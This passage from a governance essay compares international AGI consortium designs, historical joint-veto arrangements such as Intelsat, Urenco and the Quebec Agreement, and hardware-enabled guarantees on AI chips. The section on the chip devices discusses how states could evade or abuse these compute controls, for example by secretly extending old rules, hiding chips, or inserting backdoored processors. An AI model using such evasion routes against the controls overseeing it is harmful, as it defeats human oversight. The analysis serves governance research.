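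A project led by the United Nations would have the strongest claim to represent everyone, but if the Security Council ran it, each of the five permanent members could block any decision. In Forethought's comparison, a UN-led project would also be less feasible and concede more to authoritarian states, but it would be more likely to include China.

| Design | Who votes | Who hosts | Who can leave |
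|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Countries, by equity, with a second test among founders | The US has half the computing power, other founders the rest | The draft treaty has no exit clause; non-members could not buy the best chips |
| MAGIC | Member states, in shares still to be agreed | One secure project | A state that left and built its own AI would break the worldwide ban |
| Bridge-power partnership | For the founding members to decide | A few sites in member states | For the founding members to decide |
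| Belfield's allied partnership | The US leads, with allies and companies | A few highly secure sites | Leaving could cost a country its access to chips |
| Belfield's inspection agency and chip agreement | Nobody votes on individual models | Each country hosts its own developers | A country that left would lose chip imports |
| Bostrom's open investment | Shareholders, by number of shares | The company's home country | Any investor, by selling |
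| UN-led project | Depends on the body that runs it | Undecided | Depends on the treaty |

The right to leave gives some parties more influence than others. New Zealand's departure from Intelsat for AGI would barely affect the project, but if the United States left, it would take half of the computing power and probably the companies doing the work. Its partners would have to consider this in every vote, so the United States might get its way without using its formal powers.

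### One project or several?

The main dispute about consortia is whether a single project is desirable. MacAskill wants one with a monopoly, at least for a short time. He argues that without competitors close behind, the developers could stop for a few months when something looked dangerous, refuse to build certain weapons, and keep the model's weights more secure. Shared control by several governments would also make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. Each government would fear the others and demand safeguards, and if one turned authoritarian, the rest could resist.

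Davidson and colleagues worry about the same kind of dictatorship but prefer several projects to a single one, so that if one attempts a power grab, the others can notice it and have the means to resist. They argue that merging projects makes exclusive access more likely, because whoever captures the single project faces nobody with comparable AI.

MacAskill's side has a good reply when the threat comes from a government, because one president can give orders to all the American companies that could otherwise check one another. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) predicts that the government will step in if a private company gets close to AGI, and that the resulting project would be hasty and have no foreign partners. It also argues that corporate governance was never designed for political power.

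The same note acknowledges that a consortium would be harder to restrain from outside than a single government's project, and that a private company would be the easiest to restrain. A company's government has far more force than the company and can watch what it does. Other countries could restrain a single government's project by threatening war or withholding chip-making equipment. A consortium could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer rivals, so its internal votes would have to provide nearly all the restraint. In MacAskill's plan, those votes leave ordinary decisions to one country. He lists concentration of power among his main hesitations when he compares the plan with well-regulated private companies.

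Some invented numbers illustrate the disagreement between the two sides. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the leaders of any given project attempt to seize power. With four projects, an attempt is more likely, but the other projects can resist it. If they stop 80% of attempts, the chance of a successful seizure is about 4%. A single project has no outside rival, so it relies on its internal rules to stop an attempt. Those rules would need to stop only one attempt in five to match the four projects. But if rivals stop 95% of attempts, the risk with four projects falls to about 1%, and the internal rules would have to stop four in five.

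Whether to merge depends on how well rivals could resist each other, which depends on how far ahead the leader gets. If AI research speeds up as suddenly as Davidson thinks possible, one of the four could be years ahead within months, and the other three would do little to check it. If progress stays gradual, the other three would be a real check on the leader, and a merger would remove it. Nobody knows which is more likely, and a merger would be much harder to undo than a decision to wait.

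The monopoly would probably be incomplete too. MacAskill does not propose China as a founder, and if China kept training its own models, the project could pause only while it stayed ahead. The bridge-power partnership would add another competitor, which would make pauses harder to agree on but give mid-sized countries some protection against an American or Chinese project that went wrong.

A consortium could also keep some internal competition. MacAskill's plan allows for more than one contractor, and two companies with separate staff and model weights could inspect each other's work. This would help protect against a disloyal executive, but much less against the government that hosted both companies.

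For any project powerful enough to become a sort of world government, Forethought also suggests fixing each country's share of the votes, because one person, one vote would reward whichever country could create digital citizens fastest. It suggests making the arrangement temporary too. MacAskill's draft treaty requires a permanent settlement within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes first, but has no rule for what happens if the parties miss the deadline. If the interim rules continued, the United States would have little reason to negotiate.

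### What governments and companies have agreed by late 2026

No government has set up anything like these projects, but several people in a position to do so have proposed weaker forms of cooperation. According to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), Sam Altman said in February 2026 that the world may need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI, and warned that centralising the technology in one company or country "could lead to ruin".

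In July Altman proposed a US-led international forum that would set standards and assess risks. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that countries and companies would get access to the technology if they joined and followed the rules. Altman wrote that the forum could "serve as a governance mechanism over the labs". It would share control if its members could veto OpenAI's decisions. A forum that only published standards would leave those decisions with OpenAI, and one in which Washington had the last word would give them to the American government.

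OpenAI repeated the call for a US-led coalition on standards on 21 September, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*. Two days later, Altman told the UN Security Council that the most important decisions cannot be made only in laboratories in San Francisco. Dario Amodei told the same meeting that no leader, company or country can manage the risks alone, according to Mediafax's *Sam Altman avertizează la ONU asupra riscurilor AI*. He asked the Council to support a ban on using AI for biological weapons and better ways to test systems and verify compliance.

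Sam Altman has reportedly described three possible outcomes for AI. In one, a single company becomes powerful enough to shut out every competitor. The other two are an international inspection agency and a merger of the leading laboratories, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026), which relays a report in The Information.

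On 30 November he and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want the laboratories to agree on these limits, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability. If the agreement is voluntary, any company can drop it. OpenAI also argues that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, which is close to Davidson's view, though OpenAI has an obvious commercial reason to hold it.

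After Trump and Xi met in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the United States and China that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments planned a direct line between them (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the dialogue would cover warnings about serious incidents, good practice in testing models and keeping human judgment in control (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

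Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites an account by the Chinese news agency Xinhua in which Xi spoke more generally about keeping AI under human control.

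None of these measures creates shared control. A hotline lets one government warn the other, but neither needs the other's consent to act. The military understanding guards against machines acting alone, but it would still allow a single president or general to give every order.

Meanwhile, the US and China are still competing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese customers can rent. According to VOA, Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. An agreement that gave foreign governments a vote over American AI would require a different president or a large change in Trump's position.

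### Can regulators in China be independent?

If China did agree to share control, one objection would be that its regulators cannot be independent. The Communist Party directs the ministries, the courts and the police, and has committees inside large companies. If a Chinese project needed approval from its developer, a safety regulator and a court, the same leadership could decide all three. Belfield's agency would have the same problem, because it would certify national regulation that this leadership could suspend.

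The objection is strong against any plan that relies on Chinese officials to restrain Chinese leaders, but much weaker against a plan that treats China and the United States as separate parties. Such a plan needs each state's approval to be independent of the other state, and China could refuse the United States far more independently than New Zealand or Japan could. The two-key system for the Thor missiles relied on the same kind of independence between states.

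Inspectors would still need to look for themselves. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet teams inspected each other's missile sites, even though the Soviet Union had no independent regulator. AI would be harder to inspect because training runs are harder to count than missiles. If foreign inspectors could see only what a government chose to show them, they might miss a secret project in the United States or China. American employees, journalists and courts would have a reasonable chance of exposing one. Their Chinese counterparts would have much less chance, so inspectors would need wider access in China, and Beijing would probably demand the same access in return.

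## What happened to earlier consortia and joint vetoes?

Governments have shared control of important technologies before, and some of those arrangements lasted for decades. Five cases are relevant to proposals for AI: the satellite organisation Intelsat, the wartime agreement between Britain and the United States on the atomic bomb, the uranium company Urenco, the failed Baruch Plan for controlling atomic energy, and the United Nations Security Council. Four questions apply to each: who could block a decision, what the strongest member did when it disagreed, how long the arrangement held, and why it ended or lasted.

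### Intelsat: a majority that shrank by agreement

MacAskill's plan for an AGI consortium takes its name and much of its structure from Intelsat. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US government committed to an international satellite system in the early 1960s without serious pressure from its allies. It wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries, and it feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private monopoly that served only rich countries. Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to work with other countries, and in August 1964 the United States, several European states, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements.

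Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which the founders estimated from telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1%, and COMSAT managed the satellites. New members together could never hold more than 17% of the votes. Forethought puts the guaranteed American minimum at 50.5%. That doesn't quite match the other figures, since reducing 60.1% by 17% gives 49.9%, but the founders clearly meant the United States to keep a majority.

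Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5%, so the Europeans, with about 31.4%, could block a decision by acting together. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia could then supply exactly enough votes, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not stop them. The United States still needed some allies. In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously.

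The interim terms stayed in force until the members agreed on permanent ones. These terms suited the United States, and its negotiators tried to prolong them because they expected their technological lead to shrink. But they had promised to renegotiate, and talks began in 1969. The permanent agreements, completed in 1971 and in force from 1973, capped the American share at 40% however much the United States used the system. COMSAT had to hand over management by 1979. Members also gained a procedure for setting up regional systems, which the United States had wanted to keep banned.

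Forethought's explanation is that the United States cared most about the early decisions, especially which type of satellite to use. AT&T was developing satellites that moved across the sky and needed expensive ground stations. The US government wanted satellites that stay above one point on Earth, which poorer countries could use with simpler equipment. By 1969 Intelsat's fixed-position satellites covered every inhabited continent, and later votes mattered less to the United States.

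The United States also had power beyond its voting share because it controlled the rockets. When France and West Germany built their own communications satellites in the early 1970s, the United States agreed to launch them only if they did not compete commercially with Intelsat. This helped persuade European governments to pay for their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979.

Competition eventually made Intelsat unnecessary to its richest members. The Soviet Union's rival system, Intersputnik, stayed small, but domestic satellites appeared in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. In 1984 President Reagan decided to let private American companies compete with Intelsat on international routes. In 2000 Congress passed a law that would restrict Intelsat's access to the American market unless it privatised, which it did in 2001. In Intelsat's 37 years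 as an intergovernmental organisation, the United States, its strongest member, never needed to break the voting rules.

### How far Intelsat resembles an AGI project

Forethought uses this history to argue that a country with a large technological lead may still choose to share control, and that both the leader and its allies can accept weighted voting with supermajorities. The history also shows that governments can move quickly. They signed the interim agreements two years after Congress passed its law, partly because the Americans negotiated with a small group and postponed the hardest questions.

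Forethought lists several differences between Intelsat and an international AGI project. The benefits of AGI could be far larger, which might make allies readier to accept a small share. Governments have been less involved in AI than they were in satellites, so they have less expertise. The United States also depends more on its allies for AI, especially on Taiwan's chip factories and the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines those factories use. That gives allies more bargaining power but could slow the negotiations. Forethought still thinks Intelsat is a useful model, though it takes no position on whether an international AGI project is desirable.

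The military difference between Intelsat and an AGI project seems to weaken the comparison more than Forethought allows. Armed forces built their own classified satellites, so Intelsat votes never governed the satellites that mattered most to the American military. A single AGI system might do both civilian and military work, and the consortium's members would be voting on both. Forethought suggests limiting full membership to close intelligence allies, or using AI to verify that nobody uses the shared models for military purposes. A small group of close allies could share secrets more easily, but it might also be less willing to confront its leader.

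Timing is another problem. Intelsat's other members waited almost nine years for a fairer share of the votes, and they could wait because the American lead was shrinking. If AI speeds up its own development, the first years could decide who holds power, and a promise to cut the American vote later would be worth little if the United States no longer needed its partners by then. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to make this trade if its lead is growing.

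### The British veto over the atomic bomb

In August 1943 President Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed a secret agreement to pool their work on the atomic bomb. Under the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), neither country would use the bomb against the other, and neither would use it against anyone else or pass on information about it without the other's consent. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would agree on the programme of work and allocate scarce materials. Churchill also gave up any claim to postwar commercial benefits beyond what the US president considered fair.

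Each country therefore had formal power to stop the other from using the bomb. But the bombs, the factories and the aircraft were all American, and no British officer held a key, whereas British officers later did for the Thor missiles.

Britain consented once to the use of the atomic bomb against Japan. Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson gave his government's agreement at a meeting of the Combined Policy Committee on 4 July 1945, twelve days before the first test explosion. *Britain and Hiroshima* (2023) points out that this consent also covered Nagasaki and any further targets in Japan that the Americans might have chosen. Churchill supported using the bomb, so the episode doesn't show what would have happened if he had refused.

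After the war the American and British governments disagreed about what they had promised. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed to continue full collaboration after Japan's defeat unless both chose to end it. In November 1945 President Truman signed a statement with the British and Canadian prime ministers calling for "full and effective cooperation". The State Department official Gordon Arneson later wrote in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* that Truman told the new British prime minister, Clement Attlee, that those words covered only basic science and did not oblige him to help Britain build reactors.

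In August 1946 the U.S. Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act*, which barred sharing even industrial information until there were enforceable safeguards against its use in weapons. According to the International Churchill Society (2013), Congress did not learn of the Quebec Agreement until 1947, so the breach was not deliberate. The act stopped most of the cooperation but left the agreement's consent clause in place for another 17 months.

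When senators learned of the clause, they wanted it removed. By then Britain could bargain with uranium. The two countries had split new ore equally since July 1946, and Britain had accumulated more than 3,000 tons while the American bomb programme, which needed about 2,500 tons a year, ran short. But Britain also needed American money. In November 1947, Senator Arthur Vandenberg said he would propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain if the Americans did not get what they wanted, according to *Memorandum of Conversation* by James Forrestal, then the secretary of defence. The aid was the Marshall Plan, which was to pay for much of western Europe's recovery.

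The two sides settled on 7 January 1948. At a meeting of the Combined Policy Committee (1948), the three governments agreed to treat all their earlier atomic agreements as void, including the consent clause, with four exceptions. They also weakened the rule on sharing secrets with other countries, so that each government had to consult the others first but no longer needed their consent. The United States got all the uranium from the Belgian Congo for two years, plus a claim on Britain's stockpile. Britain got an exchange of information on agreed subjects, as far as American law allowed.

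In *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, Lovett (1948) told a congressional committee that the United States stood to learn more than it gave. He also said that the British negotiators had arrived under orders not to ship any of their uranium, but changed their minds when the Americans explained how badly the American bomb programme needed it. Neither side treated the settlement as a treaty, so the Senate did not have to approve it.

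Attlee tried to recover part of the veto in December 1950, when he feared that Truman might use the bomb in the Korean War. Jessup (1950), in *Memorandum for the Record*, reports that Truman told Attlee he would not consider using it without consulting Britain. When Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing, Truman refused, saying that writing would not improve a man's word. Truman's advisers reminded him the next day that Congress had fought to end such commitments, and the two governments published a weaker statement. American officials then asked the British to delete the promise from their minutes, but the British deleted it only from the copy they gave the Americans.

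Britain's veto over American weapons lasted less than four and a half years, and Britain gave it up without ever refusing consent. Britain had already begun building its own bomb in 1947, which it tested in 1952. The United States resumed close nuclear cooperation in 1958, after Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb, but did not restore the veto.

### Urenco: three governments, each with a veto

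Urenco enriches uranium in centrifuges, which raise the share of the type of uranium atom that reactors need. The same machines can also produce material for bombs. In the Treaty of Almelo, signed in March 1970, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to develop centrifuges together. The text appears in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (1971).

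A Joint Committee supervises the work. Each government has one representative with one vote, and every decision must be unanimous, so any one government can block it. The committee must give its approval before anyone exports the technology, licenses it abroad, changes who owns the joint companies, or builds a major plant. It also decides on secrecy and on safeguards against weapons use. It can give the companies binding orders, but it does not run their ordinary business.

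The treaty has several ways to keep one government's refusal from paralysing the others:

- If a member wants more enrichment for its own customers and its partners will not pay, the companies must still meet the orders, provided that the member finances the difference.
- A member with a new research programme must first offer it to the joint companies. If they do not accept within four months, the member can carry it out alone, though it must offer them the results before using them.
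- A dispute about what the treaty means can go to three arbitrators, who decide by majority. Any government can prevent this on security grounds.

The treaty forbids members from setting up a competing centrifuge business. After the first ten years, any member may withdraw with one year's notice, but the obligations on weapons, safeguards and secrecy continue until the governments arrange replacements. All three members must agree in writing to any change to the treaty.

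The members have disagreed. In the late 1970s the Dutch parliament objected to a contract to enrich uranium for Brazil, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Britain and West Germany wanted to go ahead. The Dutch government eventually agreed, after long negotiations over safeguards for the plutonium that Brazil's reactors would produce. In 2013 Britain announced that it wanted to sell its third of the company, and the German owners were also interested in selling. The governments and owners talked for years without a sale. The plants kept running meanwhile, so the deadlock did little harm.

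The unanimity rule did not stop theft. In the mid-1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, copied centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan, which used them to make material for nuclear weapons. The Joint Committee could veto only transfers submitted for its approval. A consortium that required unanimity to share an AI model's weights would have the same weakness.

Even so, the treaty remains in force after 55 years, and its entry in the Dutch government's official database, *Agreement between the Kingdom of the Netherlands, the Federal Republic of Germany* (1970), gives no end date. The partners have also used their vetoes to limit the terms on which they admit others. A 1992 agreement with the United States allowed Urenco to build a plant there. A treaty published by the Dutch government (2005) covers Urenco's joint venture with the French company Areva to develop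 and make centrifuges.

The unanimity rule has most likely lasted because each member gained more from the partnership than it could expect alone. In 1970 the United States and the Soviet Union dominated enrichment, and three medium-sized countries had a better chance of competing together. Joint control probably also made it easier for West Germany's neighbours to accept an enrichment industry there. Each country now has a plant on its own territory, so none depends entirely on another's goodwill. The committee also deals with a narrow subject, and the three governments are close allies with similar policies on nuclear weapons. The partnership has also survived commercial trouble. *URENCO 1970‒2020*, by the Laka Foundation, a Dutch group critical of nuclear power, reports a large surplus of enrichment capacity and shrinking orders after fifty years.

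### The Baruch Plan: abolishing the veto

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US representative to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority for atomic energy. It would own or manage the most dangerous activities, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material, and would inspect the rest. Countries that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had only after the control system was working.

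The Acheson-Lilienthal report, the American report on which Baruch based his plan, had no clause about the veto. It proposed spreading nuclear plants among many countries, so that if one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would have warning and plants of their own. MacAskill's proposal to divide the data centres of an AGI project follows similar reasoning. Acheson thought Baruch's talk of punishment would only give the Soviet Union a reason to reject the plan, since other countries would respond to a serious violation whatever the voting rules.

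The Soviet Union proposed the reverse, banning atomic weapons and destroying existing ones before setting up controls. In June 1947 it offered limited inspections, still subject to the Security Council's veto. Baruch's side won nearly every vote. The commission approved the main principles by 10 votes to 0 in December 1946, with the Soviet Union abstaining, and by 10 to 1 the following September. In November 1948 the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6. Its *Resolution 191 (III)* (1948) called on the commission to resume its work, which had stopped that May. These votes could not force a country to admit inspectors, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

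The foreword to a study that the U.S. Congress published in 1972 calls the plan "an early, serious attempt" at international control. Historians disagree about how serious it was and whether Stalin would have accepted any plan that delayed his bomb. But the voting terms alone gave him a strong reason to refuse. Most UN members then sided with the United States, so without a veto the Soviet Union could expect to lose any vote on whether it had broken the rules. It would also have had to accept inspections while the United States was still the only country with atomic bombs.

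Abolishing the veto would have prevented any one country from blocking punishment once the system began. But the system could not begin without the Soviet Union, which could block it by refusing to join. Any proposed AI agreement that lets other members outvote China or the United States has the same problem.

### The Security Council: vetoes for the strongest

The Security Council kept the veto that Baruch wanted to limit. It has 15 members, of which five are permanent: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. A decision on anything beyond procedure needs nine votes in favor and no permanent member voting against. One permanent member can therefore block a decision alone, while elected members can block one only if seven of them withhold their votes. Under the UN Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes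 on sanctions or military force, so a permanent member can veto such measures against itself.

On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, 11 of the 15 members of the UN Security Council voted for a resolution demanding that Russia withdraw. Russia vetoed it. The General Assembly later condemned the invasion by a large majority, but its resolutions do not bind states. Other countries imposed sanctions on their own authority.

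Countries can also use vetoes to protect allies. In March 2024 Russia blocked the renewal of the expert panel that monitored UN sanctions on North Korea, although 13 members voted to keep it. The monitoring stopped because the panel needed a vote to continue, but the sanctions stayed in force because ending them would also have needed a vote. A country with a veto could end an AI inspection agency in the same way if the agency's mandate expired regularly.

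The Council has used a different default at least once. In 2015 it lifted sanctions on Iran as part of a deal to limit Iran's nuclear programme. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could only help to bring them back. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September over the objections of Russia and China, which continued to dispute their legality. The method worked because every permanent member had agreed in advance to apply it to another country. A permanent member seems much less likely to accept it for itself.

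Countries with a veto in the UN Security Council can still be pressured. In 1956 Britain and France vetoed a resolution during their attack on Egypt to regain control of the Suez Canal, but they withdrew anyway, largely because the United States refused to support the falling British pound. The veto also cannot stop a determined state from using force. The United States and its allies bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without the Council's authorisation.

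The veto has lasted since 1945 partly because amending the UN Charter requires the consent of all five permanent members. The founders accepted the veto to keep the strongest states inside the organisation. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had lost Japan, Germany and Italy, and the United States never joined it.

### Which vetoes held?

The British veto ended soonest, and it was the only one meant to stop the strongest member from using equipment it already had. Urenco's rule covers exports and plants, and the Security Council's veto covers the organisation's own decisions. A foreign government's veto over an AI model running in an American data centre would be most like the British veto.

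Members whose vetoes lasted could usually offer something the others still needed. Britain's scientists gave it influence in 1943, but that influence faded once the United States had a working bomb. Britain could also trade uranium, but Britain needed American aid more than the Americans needed the ore. Countries that contributed money or researchers at the start of an AGI project might likewise lose their influence when training finished. Those that supplied something every month, such as electricity for the data centres, would be in a better position.

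The rules for changing an agreement also matter. Each permanent member of the Security Council can block the abolition of its veto, and so can each member of Urenco. Britain also had to consent to losing its veto, but it did so under financial pressure. Secrecy made this easier, because few people in Britain or the United States knew that the clause existed and the public could not campaign to keep it.

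Five cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most. Urenco's members needed each other, but they were also friendly, had equal votes and cooperated in only one industry, and any of these could explain why it survived. The five cases are also famous, and a search for forgotten joint ventures might find many that collapsed even though their members depended on each other. A veto that lasts has not necessarily worked well, since the Security Council's veto has lasted partly because it lets its holders escape punishment.

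AI could also weaken partners' dependence on each other. A satellite could not replace the country that hosted its ground station, but AGI, by most definitions, could do the work of a partner's researchers and might eventually help replace its factories.

| Case | Who could block | What the strongest member did when it disagreed | How long it held | Why it ended or lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | The US; the Europeans together, on some matters for only 60 days | Bargained, accepted fewer votes, and later allowed rivals | 1964–2001 | Rich members no longer needed it |
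| Quebec Agreement | Britain or the US, on paper | Pressed Britain to give up its veto, with aid at stake | 1943–1948 | The US held the bombs, and Britain needed its money |
| Urenco | Any of the three governments | No member dominated; the three negotiated | Since 1971 | Probably mutual benefit, a narrow subject and similar policies |
| Baruch Plan | Any state whose participation it needed, by staying out | The US kept its bombs and its main terms | Never began | The Soviet Union would not accept being outvoted |
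| Security Council | Any of the five permanent members | Used its veto or acted without the Council | Since 1945 | Each holder can block its abolition |

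## How could AI chips enforce rules that several states must approve?

Britain could not enforce its veto over the atomic bomb, because American bombs worked without British consent. One proposal is to equip AI chips with a device that lets them run only under rules that several states have signed. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, call the device a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. One of them, David "davidad" Dalrymple, came up with the idea, and ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, commissioned the study.

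The device would take the place of a neutral inspector. Two rival governments may each want proof that the other is keeping to a limit, but neither wants to reveal how its models work, and there is no outside body that both trust.

### A second processor inside the case

Each AI chip would share a sealed case with a small "guarantee processor", which can read all the data and instructions going in and out. If someone tries to open the case, sensors erase the secret key that the device uses to sign its statements. The device could also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip.

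Suppose the states agree that no training run may use more than 10^27 calculations. A large run spreads its work over many thousands of chips. Each guarantee processor counts its own chip's calculations and attaches a signed receipt to whatever the chip passes on. The next device adds its count to the receipts that arrive, without counting the same work twice, so the finished model comes with a total for the whole run. If any step would push the total over the limit, the processor blocks it. Foreign governments learn only that the total did not exceed the limit.

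The devices could also keep model weights encrypted everywhere outside the sealed cases and send them only to other approved devices. Unlike a split decryption key, this would still protect the weights while the model runs.

The processor can detect a computation but not its purpose, so a search for flaws in a computer system looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. A developer might also assemble one large system from several smaller models, each below the limit. Petrie and colleagues suggest setting limits low enough to account for this and requiring developers to report their training runs to a regulator.

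Each side must also trust that the other has not hidden a backdoor in the device. Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the processors gave different outputs. Neither bloc could then use a backdoor alone, but either could disable chips by supplying a processor built to give different outputs. Petrie and Aarne (2025) write in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that three processors, any two of which could outvote the third, would reduce that danger.

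Inspectors would also test finished devices. If a factory produced 1,000 compromised devices and inspectors examined one in every thousand devices at random, they would have a 63% chance of examining at least one of the compromised ones.

### Three features of the approval design

The rules would reach the chips as updates to the guarantee processor's built-in software. Each approving state, or "approver", would hold a secret key for signing updates, and the factory would store the matching public keys in every device for checking the signatures. The device would not install an update without the required signatures.

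In the basic design, all the approvers must sign a new update. The approvers would probably be a few major states or blocs, and smaller states could form a bloc that acts as one approver. Unanimity prevents any group of states from using the rules against another approver. But a new restriction passes only when the approver least worried about the risk accepts it. Adding approvers slows every negotiation and makes it more likely that one of them will be very relaxed about risk.

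Each update also expires after a set time, such as three months, so that owners cannot keep an old, looser set of rules forever. Expiry takes effect without a message, so the owner cannot stop it by blocking messages to the chip, as they could with a command to switch off. The lifetime can differ from one update to the next, and the first ones might last only a month so that the states could repair mistakes quickly.

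Expiry could let one approver extort the others. If the approvers cannot agree on the next update in time, every chip locks, so one of them could wait until the last week and then demand trade concessions in return for its signature. A state with few AI chips would be in the best position to do this because a shutdown would harm it least. A state that had secretly found a way around the device on its own chips would lose nothing.

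Aarne and Petrie therefore let a smaller group of approvers extend the current rules, so a refusal blocks new rules but no longer shuts down the industry. This allows a different form of cheating. After all the approvers agree on a stricter update, one of them could secretly sign an extension of the old rules and run some of its data centres under them. Those chips could not detect that a newer update exists.

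With three approvers, the number of signatures needed for an extension decides which danger is greater.

| Signatures needed to extend the old rules | Who could extend them behind the others' backs | Who could lock all chips by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any one approver | Only all three together |
| 2 | Any two | Any two |
| 3 | Nobody | Any one |

No row removes both dangers. A larger group would do better. If four of seven approvers had to sign, it would take four states either to extend the rules secretly or to lock the chips. But all seven would also have to agree on every new rule.

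Chips could also help catch secret extensions by proving to foreign governments which update they are running, and the device could prevent an owner from going back to an older one. A state could still claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit and run them in a hidden data centre. Alternatively, each approver's signing key could be locked inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs, so that the approver could not sign two conflicting updates. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of this second method to further research.

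Extensions also favor approvers that like the current rules, because the old limit stays in force if one approver refuses every change. Each year, developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer calculations, so a fixed limit gradually allows more capable models. An approver that wants looser rules can therefore get them by refusing to change the limit.

### Unanimity or a vote?

The approvers could instead use a k-of-n rule, with more votes for some states than others. Suppose there are ten votes and an update needs seven. A state with four votes can block any update. If a state has only three, the others could pass a rule that slows a type of chip or model used mainly in that state, perhaps to force it to share its technology.

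They might also be able to remove it from the group. Petrie and Aarne note that an update could change the rules for accepting later updates. If nothing prevented this, seven members could approve an update that deleted the other three members' votes, and the seven could then become the only authority. If updates required unanimity, no member could be removed without its own approval.

For these reasons Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand enough votes for a veto, which would bring the design back close to requiring unanimity. They see one argument for accepting fewer votes, which is that a supermajority could restrain a state that was becoming too powerful. States might agree to this if none of them knew which state it would be. That seems unlikely while the United States is so far ahead in computing power, because it would probably expect to be the one restrained.

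A compromise would be to require fewer signatures for software repairs than for new restrictions. Petrie and Aarne allow for different approvers for different kinds of update. But a few states could hide a new restriction in an update that they described as a repair. Unless the device could detect this itself, the lower threshold would in effect apply to every update.

### Licences for particular actions

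The states could also require a licence for a particular action, such as one very large training run. A time-limited licence works as an off-switch because the states can decline to renew it.

The right number of signatures depends on what the licence is meant to protect. If every approver must sign, any one of them can prevent a training run, whereas if one signature is enough, the run goes ahead unless all of them refuse. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring only one signature as protection against abuse, because no single government could then shut down a user's chips. That would be a poor way to share control over a dangerous training run, since a developer would need only its own government's approval. A sensible scheme might require all the signatures for the few largest runs and one for ordinary operation.

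Aarne and Petrie also describe a "mutual veto", under which each bloc could disable much of the others' AI computing power or block training runs that would push beyond existing models. They don't expect states to use it often. The veto is meant to give bargaining power to a state that is falling behind, so that the leader slows down or shares its technology.

### Computations that nobody could forbid

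Instead of locking completely, an expired device could return to a fallback set of rules that always permits small computations. Petrie and colleagues compare this to a bill of rights, because no later update could take the permission away. The other safeguards mainly protect states from one another, so they would not stop a group of governments from agreeing on censorship or surveillance. Under the fallback rules, people could at least keep running small models.

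The device would have to confirm that it belonged to a small cluster of chips with only a slow connection to the outside world. The approvers could also permanently permit certain larger jobs, such as running a particular model with its safeguards in place, or a common scientific simulation.

With these fallback rules, a failed negotiation would do much less damage because most everyday uses of AI could continue. The approvers might therefore not need a way to extend old rules. Some states might also accept a k-of-n vote without a veto, because they could always rely on the fallback rules. Major states probably would not, because those rules would stop them from developing advanced AI until the dispute ended.

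Nobody could reliably correct a mistake in the fallback rules, because if the approvers could force a change to them, they could also abolish the rights in them. A model that seemed safe when they approved it might prove dangerous a year later, and chips running under the fallback rules could keep using it. The limit on cluster size could also become outdated. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are small by current standards, but if such methods improve, many permitted clusters could together do what the rules forbid one large cluster to do. Petrie and colleagues consider fallback rules very difficult to get right and do not expect them in the earliest devices.

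### Rules that limit future rules

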